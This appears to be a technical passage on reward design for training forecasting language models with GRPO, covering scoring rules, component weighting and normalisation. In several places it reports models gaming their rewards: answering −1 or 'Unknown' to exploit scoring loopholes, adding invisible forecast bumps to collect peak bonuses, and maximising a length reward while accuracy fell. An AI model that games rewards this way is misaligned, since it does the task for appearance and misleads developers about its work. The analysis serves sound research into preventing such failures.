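Damani and colleagues tested the Brier and logarithmic scores on a guessing game with five options. The model saw up to five past draws and could either predict the next one or answer −1 with zero confidence. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time and was never right. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score only lowered accuracy from 62.1% to 59.5%. The game's instructions mentioned the −1 option, which probably made the loophole easier to find.

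Adding the Brier term to the correctness reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Damani and colleagues also adapted a method from Stangel and colleagues that avoids the collapse without a reward for correctness. They started from a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to the part of the response about confidence. Accuracy was similar, at 62.0%, but the calibration gap was larger than with the combined reward, at 0.08.

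### Why OpenForecaster counts correctness twice

The theorem shows which answer earns the most reward, but that answer's advantage over others may be too small to teach the model much. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had this problem when they trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 52,000 open-ended questions written from news articles. A second language model judged whether each answer matched the true one.

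They compared three rewards. The first was accuracy alone, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second, which they call the Brier score, was 1 − (1 − confidence)² for a right answer and −confidence² for a wrong one. This is the full reward from Damani and colleagues, so it already counts correctness once. The third was the sum of the first two, so it counts correctness twice.

The resulting models answered 207 test questions from July 2025 news. Training on accuracy alone gave a negative average Brier score, worse than the 0 that a model gets by always stating zero confidence. Training on the Brier reward alone fixed that and improved accuracy, but the sum gave the best accuracy of the three and about as good a Brier score.

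The model trained only on the Brier score answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the questions, compared with about 4% for the model trained on the sum. A model trained on accuracy alone gains no reward by answering "Unknown", since that answer is never right.

The arithmetic explains the difference. If an answer has chance c of being right and the model states that chance honestly, the expected Brier reward is

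c × (1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − c) × c² = c²

With accuracy added, it is c + c². "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0 either way.

| Chance of being right | Brier reward only | Accuracy plus Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.44 |

Under the Brier reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores on average only 0.0025 more than "Unknown" if the model states 5%. If the model is slightly overconfident and states 15%, the guess loses 0.0075 on average. Adding the accuracy reward turns that loss into a gain of 0.0425, so training reinforces the guess even before the model's stated probabilities are well calibrated.

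The extra accuracy term depends on the answer and not on the stated confidence, so for a given answer, the model still gets the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly. Chandak and colleagues left the term out for yes-or-no questions, where the model reports a probability for a fixed event and has no answer to avoid.

This reward trains only one answer and its probability. When *AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air with it, the Brier score improved on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the paper's own questions. Those questions had about eight possible answers on average, and the researchers had to spread the leftover probability evenly over the answers the model hadn't named. They think the score worsened mainly because this model had trained on fixed sets of articles and searched less at test time, but the even spread may have hurt too.

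### Smooth forecasts and visible peaks

A numerical forecast usually gives a single value for each hour, even if the forecaster considers many values possible. Xu and colleagues describe such a forecast as a summary of a probability distribution. The score determines which summary has the highest expected reward, and for MSE it is the mean. If the possible temperatures for an hour have mean m and variance v, a forecast of f has an expected squared error of v + (f − m)², which is lowest when f equals m. Statisticians call m the conditional mean because it is the average given what the forecaster knows.

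If the timing of a peak is uncertain, the conditional mean can be unlike any outcome that could happen. Suppose a transformer's oil stays at 20 degrees for seven hours, except for one hour at 26 degrees, which is equally likely to be hour 3, 4 or 5. The mean for each of those three hours is 22 degrees, so the forecast with the lowest expected MSE is 22 degrees for all three and 20 degrees for the rest.

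The structural reward, given for placing a forecast peak close to a true one, favours a different forecast. The table assumes a tolerance of one hour and a forecast of 20 degrees for the other four hours.

| Forecast for hours 3, 4 and 5 | Expected MSE | Credit for the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 22, 22 | 3.43 | None |
| 22, 22.1, 22 | 3.43 | Full |
| 21, 24, 21 | 4.29 | Full |
| 20, 26, 20 | 6.86 | Full |

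The plateau earns no structure reward, because none of its values is higher than both neighbours. Raising hour 4 by a tenth of a degree earns the full structure reward and adds almost nothing to the MSE. The sum of the two rewards is therefore highest for a nearly flat forecast with a bump that no operator would notice. On a longer series, a tiny ripple throughout the forecast would earn the full structure reward wherever the true peaks fell.

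A developer who wants visible peaks has to set a minimum height, and the conflict then raises the expected error. If a peak must stand at least three degrees above its neighbours, a forecast that earns full credit whichever hour turns out hot has an expected MSE of at least 4.29, which is 25% more than the plateau's. The forecast 21, 24, 21 achieves that minimum.

The formula that turns errors into rewards can also change which forecast scores best. Cast-R1's logarithmic formula flattens out as the error grows, so a very large error lowers the reward only slightly more than a large one, which makes risky forecasts more attractive. With the normalised error in this formula, the expected score is 0.635 for the plateau, 0.642 for the 21, 24, 21 forecast and 0.636 for the full peak at hour 4. The accuracy term therefore no longer favours the mean, even before any bonus for peaks. A developer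 who wants the conditional mean to remain the best forecast would have to use the negative squared error directly as the reward.

Whether to accept a higher MSE depends on what the forecast is for. An operator who must start extra cooling before the oil passes 25 degrees gets no warning from a plateau at 22, even though the hot hour is certain to come. A forecast that shows the peak an hour off would be more useful to the operator. The plateau is better for a trader who buys power hour by hour and whose losses grow with the square of each error.

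The developer can sometimes avoid the choice by asking the model for more than one series of numbers. Xu and colleagues list proper scores for whole distributions, such as the continuous ranked probability score. A model trained on one of these could report that each of the three hours has a one-in-three chance of reaching 26 degrees, but it couldn't report that exactly one of them will. The developer could also ask for the highest temperature in the window as a separate number. The right answer is 26 whichever hour reaches it, and scoring this number doesn't interfere with the hourly forecast.

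### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general result about which added rewards are safe in reinforcement learning. They studied shaping rewards, which are extra rewards given during a task to guide a learner towards a distant goal. If a developer rewards steps towards the goal but doesn't penalize steps away from it, the learner can collect rewards by going in circles, as a learner riding a simulated bicycle once did.

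The safe kind of payment starts by giving every state of the task a number, called its potential. Each step then earns

extra reward = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much less later rewards count. If γ is 1, the potentials in between cancel over a complete task, leaving the final potential minus the starting one. The learner can't change its starting state, and the final potential is set to zero, so the extra reward adds up to the same total on every route and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

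The result helps little when a program scores each answer only once, because the task then has a single step, from the prompt to the finished answer. If the final potential is zero, the extra reward is minus the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every answer in the group. GRPO removes this term when it subtracts the group mean, so the term has no effect on training. Bonuses for peaks or for confident probabilities depend on the answer itself, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

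Shaping can help if a program scores unfinished work. In a four-day temperature forecast, the potential could be the accuracy of the days written so far, so the training signal would identify a wrong day sooner. This would work only if the update credited each day's tokens separately. Standard GRPO gives every token the same advantage, based on the whole answer's total reward, and the shaping rewards cancel out in that total.

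Training must also include the later deductions when it updates the action that earned a potential-based reward. The agent in *AlphaBet* can carry a notebook from one forecast date to the next, but each date's update uses only that date's reward. If a developer added a potential-based reward for a useful notebook, the agent would receive it on the date it wrote the notes. The matching deduction would come on the next date, too late to affect the update for those notes. The agent could therefore learn to write whatever notes raise the potential, even if they didn't improve its forecasts.

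## How scales and weights change what the model learns

The previous section compared rewards by which forecast scores highest under each. During training, though, the model learns from a few answers at a time, and the size of the differences between their rewards determines which qualities it learns quickly and which it barely learns. Developers set those differences, often unintentionally, when they choose the formula that turns an error into a score and the size of each bonus or penalty.

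### What better accuracy earns

Time-R1 and Cast-R1 use different curves to convert forecast error into a score. The table shows how much reward each accuracy term adds for two improvements. The first lowers the normalised error from 10, a very bad forecast, to 1, the error of a flat line at the true mean. The second lowers it from 1 to 0, a perfect forecast. The last column shows the maximum reward for matching peaks and troughs.

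| Reward | Error from 10 to 1 | Error from 1 to 0 | All peaks and troughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-R1, first version | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Time-R1, published version | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Cast-R1 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures were calculated from the printed formulas, not measured in training. They assume that the program divides the error by the variance of the true series and that the logarithm in Cast-R1 is natural. Tao and colleagues confirm the division for Cast-R1, but Luo and colleagues don't specify it. The row for the published Time-R1 also uses a weight of 1 wherever a weight is missing.

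Under the first Time-R1 formula, a model earns almost three times as much reward for matching every peak and trough as for removing all the error of a flat-line forecast. Under the published formula, it earns about half as much for matching the peaks and troughs as for removing the error. Over this range, changing the constant between the two versions has the same effect as multiplying the weight on accuracy by five.

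The first formula gives a large reward for accuracy, but mostly for improving terrible forecasts to mediocre ones. That could help a model that still writes wildly wrong numbers, but it does little for one that already beats a flat line. The published formula has the opposite weakness. Every error above 3 scores less than 0.005, so the term hardly distinguishes bad forecasts from terrible ones.

Real answers in a group usually differ by less than this. For a four-day temperature series with four afternoon peaks, we can compare the reward for cutting the normalised error from 0.5 to 0.4 with the reward for matching one more peak.

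| Reward | Error from 0.5 to 0.4 | One more peak of four |
|---|---|---|
| Time-R1, first version | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| Time-R1, published version | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Cast-R1 | 0.026 | 0.025 |

In Cast-R1, the two improvements add about the same reward, even though accuracy has seven times the nominal weight of peaks. The trend and seasonal terms would add a little to the accuracy side. A developer can make this comparison in a few minutes before training and learn more about the reward's balance from it than from the weights alone.

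### One bad answer can hide the differences between good ones

The curve matters even when accuracy is the only component. *REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters that combines forecasts instead of writing them. The model reads a description of a series and assigns weights to four specialised forecasting models, for example 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Since the true values are known in training, a program can calculate the best possible mix in hindsight. The error gap is the MSE of the model's mix minus the MSE of the best mix.

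The obvious reward is minus the error gap. Zhang and colleagues show what goes wrong with a group of five answers, whose gaps run from 0.001 to 2. They propose this score instead, with k set to 20:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + k × error gap)

The table gives the advantages under both rewards.

| Error gap | Advantage with minus the gap | Score | Advantage with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
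| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.93 |
| 2 | −1.94 | 0.02 | −1.10 |

When the reward is minus the gap, the last answer's gap is so large that it accounts for most of the standard deviation. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which leaves the best two answers only 0.012 apart, even though the second-best answer's gap is ten times the best answer's. The update reinforces four of the five answers, including one whose gap is 500 times the smallest. With the new score, the best two answers are 0.379 apart, about 32 times as far, and the update reinforces only those two.

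The new score helps partly because it can't fall below zero, which limits how much damage a very bad answer can do. If the worst gap were 20 instead of 2, the distance between the best two answers would shrink from 0.012 to 0.001 under the simple reward, but only from 0.379 to 0.374 under the new score.

Multiplying the simple reward by 100 wouldn't change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would also grow a hundredfold. Adding a constant wouldn't change them either, because GRPO subtracts the mean. Only a nonlinear function can change the relative distances between answers. However, scaling cancels out only when it applies to the total reward. If a developer multiplies one component of a composite reward by 100, the other components keep their size, so that component gets 100 times more weight relative to them.

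### Seven ways to turn an error into a score

Zhang and colleagues compared their mapping with two other bounded ones, an exponential mapping, e^(−10 × gap), and a linear mapping, max(0, 1 − 2 × gap). The next table applies these formulas and the curves from Time-R1 and Cast-R1 to their five gaps, treating each gap as if it were a normalised error. It shows how far apart the resulting advantages are.

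| Mapping | Distance between the best two | Distance between the worst two |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the gap | 0.012 | 1.97 |
| Time-R1, first version | 0.012 | 1.95 |
| Time-R1, published version | 0.024 | 1.36 |
| Linear with a floor | 0.039 | 0 |
| Cast-R1 | 0.044 | 1.18 |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| REATS | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The first Time-R1 curve is also bounded, but it is so gentle over this range that it is almost straight and gives the same result as minus the gap. A mapping separates good answers only if it is steep where they fall.

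Mappings that are steep near zero distinguish poorly between answers with larger gaps. The linear mapping scores every gap above 0.5 as zero, so a group made up entirely of such answers gives the model nothing to learn from. The exponential mapping becomes almost as flat, with a slope of only 0.01 at a gap of 0.69. The REATS mapping declines much more slowly, so its slope there is about nine times as large. Early in training, when most answers are poor, the model needs that slope to learn which are less poor.

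Zhang and colleagues set three requirements for choosing k. The score should drop by 0.05 to 0.20 as the gap goes from 0 to 0.01, lie between 0.20 and 0.50 at a gap of 0.1, and stay above 0.05 at a gap of 0.3. The REATS mapping meets all three for any k from 10 to 25. The linear mapping can't meet them at any k, because the first requires k to be at least 5 and the third requires it to be below about 3.2. So the comparison favours the REATS mapping from the start, though the requirements are sensible.

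Zhang and colleagues tried four mappings on exchange rates and electricity use, and the REATS mapping gave the lowest test error. Using minus the gap as the reward did about as well as the other two mappings or worse. The researchers also trained with four published variants of GRPO to test whether a better training algorithm could make up for the simple reward. The table shows test MSE.

| Dataset | GRPO, minus the gap | Best of four variants, minus the gap | GRPO, REATS mapping |
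|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.1753 | 0.1712 | 0.1587 |
| Electricity use | 0.1503 | 0.1475 | 0.1463 |
| Weather | 0.0167 | 0.0324 | 0.0061 |

The mapping has the lowest error in the table on all three datasets, but the comparison may not isolate the mapping's effect. The default REATS reward gives a weight of 0.8 to the error score and 0.2 to a second score, which rewards choosing weights close to the best ones. With that default, the paper's main results are 0.1476 for electricity, which is level with the best variant, and 0.0206 for weather, which is worse than plain GRPO with the simple reward. The lower figures in the table probably come from runs with the error score alone, which Zhang and colleagues found to work best on those two datasets. On exchange rates the second score helped, so part of the gain there may come from that score rather than the mapping.

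If that reading is right, a term with a nominal weight of 0.2 more than tripled the error on weather. A weight of 0.5 on the same term did harm on all three datasets. The term can do harm even though the best weights give the lowest error. If two of the four models make nearly identical forecasts, any split of weight between them is equally accurate, but the second score penalizes every split except one.

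Each answer in REATS contains ten sets of weights, and the reward averages over them, although the finished system uses only the first. Training with one set per answer raised the average error across eight datasets from 0.108 to 0.119. Averaging over ten sets may separate the answers in a group better than scoring one set does. The targets for the other nine sets are only close to the best mix, so the model can beat them and produce a negative gap. The formula divides by zero when the gap is −0.05, so a developer who copies it should count negative gaps as zero.

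A developer whose model writes the forecast itself can't simply reuse k = 20, because there is no best mix to subtract. On noisy data, even an excellent forecaster may have a normalised error of 0.4. With k = 20, errors of 0.5 and 0.4 would score 0.09 and 0.11, and the steep part of the curve would cover errors too low for any forecast to reach. With k = 2, the same errors would score 0.50 and 0.56.

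The steep curve also encourages gambling, much more than Cast-R1's logarithm does. Suppose one forecast is certain to have a gap of 0.1, while another has an even chance of a gap of 0 or 0.4. The second has twice the average gap, but with k = 20 its expected score is 0.56, compared with 0.33 for the first. A mixture of four models may leave little room for such bets, though a model free to write any numbers has more. The low test errors suggest that such bets did little harm in REATS.

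### Which component the update follows

A component's nominal weight is the weight the developer assigns to it. Its effective weight is the nominal weight times the standard deviation of the component's reward among the answers in the group.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a formula for how closely the advantage follows each component. The components in it already include their nominal weights:

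correlation with the advantage = (component's variance + its covariances with the other components) ÷ (component's spread × total's spread)

The formula follows from how GRPO computes the advantage. The total includes the component, which contributes its variance, and the other components, which contribute their covariances with it. A covariance is positive if two components tend to be high in the same answers and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. If the components are unrelated, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to the component's effective weight divided by the spread of the total.

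For example, take a reward with Cast-R1's weights for accuracy, peaks and troughs, and suppose the three scores are unrelated.

| Component | Nominal weight | Spread | Effective weight | Correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.64 |
| Peaks | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.55 |
| Troughs | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.55 |

The total's spread is the square root of 0.035² + 0.030² + 0.030², which is 0.055. Dividing each reward's effective weight by 0.055 gives its correlation with the total. Accuracy has seven times the nominal weight of peaks but only slightly more influence on the update, and peaks and troughs together have more influence than accuracy does.

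The spreads are invented but plausible. In a day of electricity prices with two peaks, the score for peaks can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so it can vary a lot between answers. Eight forecasts by the same model may have similar errors. A spread of 0.05 in Cast-R1's accuracy score corresponds to normalised errors that vary by about 0.15 around 0.5. With these spreads, giving the accuracy score seven times the influence of the peak score would require a nominal weight 42 times as large as the weight on peaks.

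Ichihara and colleagues state the theorem for very large groups. The formula still works for a group of eight if it uses the spreads and covariances of those eight answers, so the effective weights change from one prompt to the next. A series that rises steadily all day has no peaks to match, so the peak term has no influence.

With probability forecasts, the effective weights can depend on the outcome. In the first section's example, the four answers were 10, 11, 12 and 13%. Their Brier rewards have a spread of about 0.0026 if the event doesn't happen and 0.020 if it does. If the reward also includes a score for the quality of the explanation that has a spread of 0.01 and is unrelated to the probability, the Brier term's correlation with the advantage is 0.25 after a "no" and 0.89 after a "yes". For an unlikely event, most updates would therefore mainly teach the model to write better explanations.

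### A test with 50 options

Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect of spread on a multi-armed bandit, a simple task in which a program repeatedly picks one of 50 options. Each option has a hidden value, and each pick returns three rewards based on that value plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the first reward, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The second reward also subtracts a tenth of the first, so the two tend to move in opposite directions. The program made eight picks per update and trained for 5,000 steps, and the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds.

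GRPO improved the second and third rewards slowly or not at all. A version that rescales each reward separately before adding them found better options sooner and improved all three. The next section covers this remedy.

The theorem explains this result. At the start, when the program picks options more or less at random, the advantage has a correlation of about 0.97 with the first reward and only 0.30 with the third, even though the third reveals an option's hidden value almost exactly. Rescaling each reward separately raises the advantage's correlation with the hidden value from about 0.31 to 0.91.

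The test shows a noisy reward obscuring a more precise one. It doesn't show GRPO giving up one goal for another, because all three rewards favour the same option on average. Noise evens out over enough updates, so a program with unlimited time would probably still find the best option. In forecasting, a peak score on noisy data might cause a similar problem, because a forecast matches small fluctuations largely by luck. But a reward with a large spread can also consistently favour the wrong goal, and more training then makes the result worse. Ichihara and colleagues saw this in a translation task, where GRPO raised a readability score but reduced accuracy.

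### Components that agree or conflict

In the example with accuracy, peaks and troughs, the components were unrelated. In practice, a forecast with the right peaks often has a lower error too. But when the timing of a peak is uncertain, the accuracy and peak components can conflict, as they did for the flat plateau and the visible peak in the previous section. The table uses the same effective weights and changes only the correlation between accuracy and each of the other two components. Peaks and troughs remain unrelated to each other.

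| Accuracy's correlation with peaks and troughs | Total's spread | Accuracy and the advantage | Peaks and the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.055 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| −0.5 | 0.030 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

When the components conflict, accuracy loses most of its influence, even though it has the largest effective weight of the three. If the correlation were below about −0.58, the last two columns would have opposite signs, and the update would on average discourage the more accurate answers. The developer therefore needs to know how the components vary together, as well as how much each one varies.

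The second column also matters, because GRPO divides by it when computing advantages. The variance of a total is the sum of all its components' variances and covariances, which is the starting point of *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). The total therefore has a larger spread, and the advantages are smaller, when the components agree than when they conflict. In the table, an answer that scores 0.05 above its group's mean gets an advantage of 0.70 in the first row and 1.64 in the last. The same gain in reward thus counts more than twice as much on prompts where accuracy and peaks conflict.

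Hu and colleagues see some use in this automatic adjustment, but they point out that a component with a large scale can dominate it. In their example, two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and the third is only weakly related to either. The third reward varies on a much larger scale and its variance makes up 91.1% of the total's variance, so the close agreement between the first two has almost no effect on the size of the advantages.

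They keep the numerator, the total reward minus its mean, but divide it by a number based only on the correlations between components, so that each component counts equally in the denominator. Every advantage in a group therefore changes by the same factor, and Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't change the direction of the group's reward-driven update. The method changes how much each group counts, but the third reward in their example still decides which answers in the group rank higher.

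That can still affect performance. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code with seven reward components, it solved 24.1% of the programming problems in a test set, compared with 15.8% under standard GRPO. They have not tested the method on forecasting. A developer who tries it there should watch the size of the updates. For three unrelated components, the new denominator is √3, or about 1.73, instead of the 0.055 in the example above. The advantages would be about 31 times smaller, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model would not be scaled down.

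### How a format penalty squeezes the valid answers

Format penalties are often the largest numbers in a forecasting reward. In Cast-R1, an answer without the required tags gets −1, and training uses groups of eight answers. Suppose seven of the eight are valid and score 0.80, 0.81 and so on up to 0.86. On their own, these seven scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, and their advantages run from −1.5 to 1.5.

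Now suppose the eighth answer leaves out a tag and gets −1. The mean falls to 0.60 and the standard deviation rises to 0.61. The advantages of the seven valid answers now span only 0.10, from 0.33 to 0.43. The update reinforces all seven almost equally, including the worst forecast, so the model learns almost nothing about forecasting from that group.

A milder penalty would lose much less. The table varies the score of the malformed answer and leaves the seven valid ones alone.

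| Score of the malformed answer | Its advantage | Span of the valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −2.43 | 1.28 |
| 0.33 | −2.63 | 0.36 |
| 0 | −2.64 | 0.22 |
| −1 | −2.64 | 0.10 |

The second row applies the REATS penalty, which subtracts 0.5 from the total, to an answer that would otherwise have scored 0.83. Lowering the malformed answer's score further, from 0.33 to −1, hardly changes its advantage, because no answer in a group of eight can have an advantage below −2.65, the negative square root of seven. Beyond a certain point, a harsher penalty does little more to discourage bad formatting and mainly shrinks the differences between the advantages of valid forecasts.

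A malformed answer must score below the valid ones. If it earned a fixed score of 0.70 on a hard prompt where honest forecasts earn 0.4, the model would do better by leaving out the tags. This is the reason to use a low fixed score like −1, whose drawbacks may be acceptable if failures are rare. If 1% of answers are malformed, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one. If 5% are malformed, about a third of groups do.

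### When every answer satisfies a component

Once every answer has the right tags and all its values, the format and completeness terms no longer affect the advantages, and GRPO divides by the smaller standard deviation that remains. In the example, the standard deviation drops from 0.61 to 0.02, so a difference of 0.01 between two forecasts affects their advantages about 30 times as much as it did when the group included the malformed answer.

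The balance of a composite reward therefore shifts during training even if the weights stay fixed. Early on, the model mostly learns to produce complete, readable answers. Later, the parts of the reward that still vary between answers determine the updates. These may be accuracy, as the developer probably intended, or a peak score that depends largely on luck. GRPO also scales up very small differences, so eight almost identical forecasts produce advantages as large as those from a group with real differences in quality.

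A reward component has no influence while no answer satisfies it. If a model at first writes flat forecasts, the peak term doesn't affect what it learns until one of the answers happens to include a peak in the right place.

Raising the weight on a component that every answer satisfies seems to have no effect, so it is easy to leave a dangerous weight in place. With a weight of 10 on completeness, nothing would change as long as every forecast had all 96 values. But a forecast one value short would lose 0.104, more than the whole range between the best and worst valid forecasts in the example.

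### Without dividing by the standard deviation

If a developer drops the division, as in the Polymarket work, the malformed answer no longer shrinks the differences between the valid answers' advantages. Those advantages run from 0.20 to 0.26, the same 0.06 range as without the malformed answer.

The problem moves from within the group to between groups. The absolute advantages in the group add up to 3.2 with the malformed answer and 0.12 without it. If 1% of answers are malformed, the 8% of groups that contain one account for roughly two-thirds of the total absolute advantage in the training data, and most of that goes into teaching the format. The size of the penalty now matters directly too, because the malformed answer's advantage is no longer capped.

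For event forecasts, the overconfidence described in the first section is a separate reason to drop the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division gives the average update a bias that depends on the current policy, and that the update is approximately unbiased without it. The bias towards overconfident forecasts becomes more extreme when the policy is already very overconfident, so overconfidence can reinforce itself. *AlphaBet* drops the division for this reason, but its proof about the bias covers only the forecasting score and doesn't show how added format terms would change the bias.

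Dropping the division doesn't correct the effective weights, because it changes every advantage in a group by the same factor and so leaves each component's correlation with the advantage unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues prove this for a variant of GRPO without the division. In their test with 50 options, that variant also learned the low-noise rewards slowly or not at all.

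## Choosing how to combine the parts

A developer can fix the balance between components before training, recalculate it for every group, or adjust it during training. A developer can also replace part of the sum with gates or constraints.

### Fixed weights from a pilot run

A pilot run requires no training. The developer takes a few hundred typical prompts, samples a group of answers to each from the starting model, and scores every component without weights. The standard deviation of a component within each group, averaged over the groups, is its typical spread. Then

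weight = influence wanted ÷ spread

The spreads in the previous section were 0.05 for accuracy and 0.30 each for peaks and troughs. With these spreads, a developer might want accuracy to have 70% of the influence.

| Component | Influence wanted | Spread | Wanted ÷ spread | Weight, scaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.933 |
| Peaks | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.033 |
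| Troughs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.033 |

If the three scores are unrelated, the new weights raise accuracy's correlation with the advantage from 0.64 under Cast-R1's weights to 0.96, and lower that of peaks from 0.55 to 0.21. But if accuracy has a correlation of −0.5 with each of the other two scores, the correlation between peaks and the advantage becomes −0.35, and the update would on average discourage well-placed peaks. The developer can also use the pilot answers to check for this, by computing their advantages with the new weights and measuring how each component correlates with those advantages.

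The main advantage of fixed weights is that the reward stays the same throughout training, so a calculation of which forecast earns the most stays valid. Their weakness is that the spreads change. If the model gets better at placing peaks and the spread for peaks drops to 0.10, peaks lose two-thirds of their effective weight. This may be harmless, because the model has mostly learned to place them by then. A bigger problem is that if the starting model writes only flat forecasts, the spread for peaks is zero and the formula gives an infinite weight, so the developer needs to cap it.

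A developer also can't tell from a pilot run which balance between the rewards they want. They need to compare several training runs, as Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) did in *DECOMPOSER*, where they trained a model to turn files of musical notes into short programs that play them. They kept the weight on reproducing the notes at 1 and varied the weight on readable code. With no weight on readability, the programs matched the music better but often listed it almost note by note. Higher weights made the code more readable and the music less accurate, and the team settled on 0.5.

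Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, automate much of the pilot run for a medical chatbot whose reward mixes yes-or-no rule checks with continuous scores from other models. Before training, they sample answers from the starting model and record each component's mean and standard deviation. During training, they subtract the mean from each component, divide by the standard deviation, and clip extreme values, for example at five standard deviations. They keep the recorded means and standard deviations fixed because rewards change quickly early in training, and updating the statistics to match would make the model's updates unstable.

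GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so apart from the cut-off, this method amounts to a fixed weight of 1 ÷ the standard deviation. But the standard deviation is calculated over the whole set of answers, not within groups. Accuracy scores might have a standard deviation of 0.20 across a mixture of easy and hard series, but only 0.05 among eight answers to the same prompt. Dividing by 0.20 would then give accuracy a quarter of the weight it would get from dividing by 0.05. All the paper's experiments on weighting use the frozen figures, so it is unclear how much freezing them helps.

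### Normalising each component in every group

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, measure the spreads afresh for every group. Their method is close to the one Ichihara and colleagues used in the test with 50 options, and works as follows:

1. Score every answer in the group on each component.
2. For each component, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation.
3. Multiply each result by its nominal weight and add them up.
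4. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

The last step stops the updates from growing as the developer adds components. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

The table applies the first three steps, with equal weights, to the four oil-temperature forecasts from the first section.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | GRPO advantage | Sum of normalised scores |
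|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 96 values, fairly close | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| B: 96 values, rough | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| C: 48 values, fairly close | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.18 |
| D: 48 values, far off | 0.0 | 0.2 | −1.67 | −2.63 |

GRPO ties B and C, but normalising each component first puts B well ahead.

Liu and colleagues call the loss of such distinctions reward collapse. It also happens between groups. Suppose there are two yes-or-no components and two answers per prompt. The worse answer satisfies neither component in either group, while the better answer satisfies one in the first group and both in the second. GRPO gives advantages of 1 and −1 in both groups. Normalising each component separately gives 1 and −1 in the first group and 2 and −2 in the second, so the model learns more from the answer that got everything right.

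Another of their examples doesn't work. Of three answers, two satisfy only the first component and one satisfies only the second, so every total is 1, every GRPO advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights its advantages are also zero, because the second score is always 1 minus the first and the normalised scores cancel.

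Within a group, GDPO is still a weighted sum, with each weight divided by that component's spread. B beats C because completeness counts about two and a half times as much relative to accuracy as it did before, and a fixed weight could have the same effect. Exact ties are rare with continuous scores such as forecast errors, so the rebalancing probably matters more than the ties.

### How well it has worked

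Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. For tool calling, they trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of its answers in the right format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO's accuracy was 1.7 points higher and its share of correctly formatted answers was 0.6 points higher.

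On the smaller model, GRPO without its division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of the answers had the right format. The correctness score could vary by 6 points and the format score by only 1, so without the division the format differences may have been too small to learn from. A developer who drops the division to avoid overconfident probabilities should therefore monitor the format score.

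In mathematics, they rewarded answers for being correct and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on problems from AIME, a US competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
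| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO does better than GRPO in both respects, but all six trained models are less accurate on these problems than before training. On the smallest model, both methods maximised the length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Normalising the components didn't stop the model from learning the easy one while getting worse at the hard one, though it helped the model recover afterwards.

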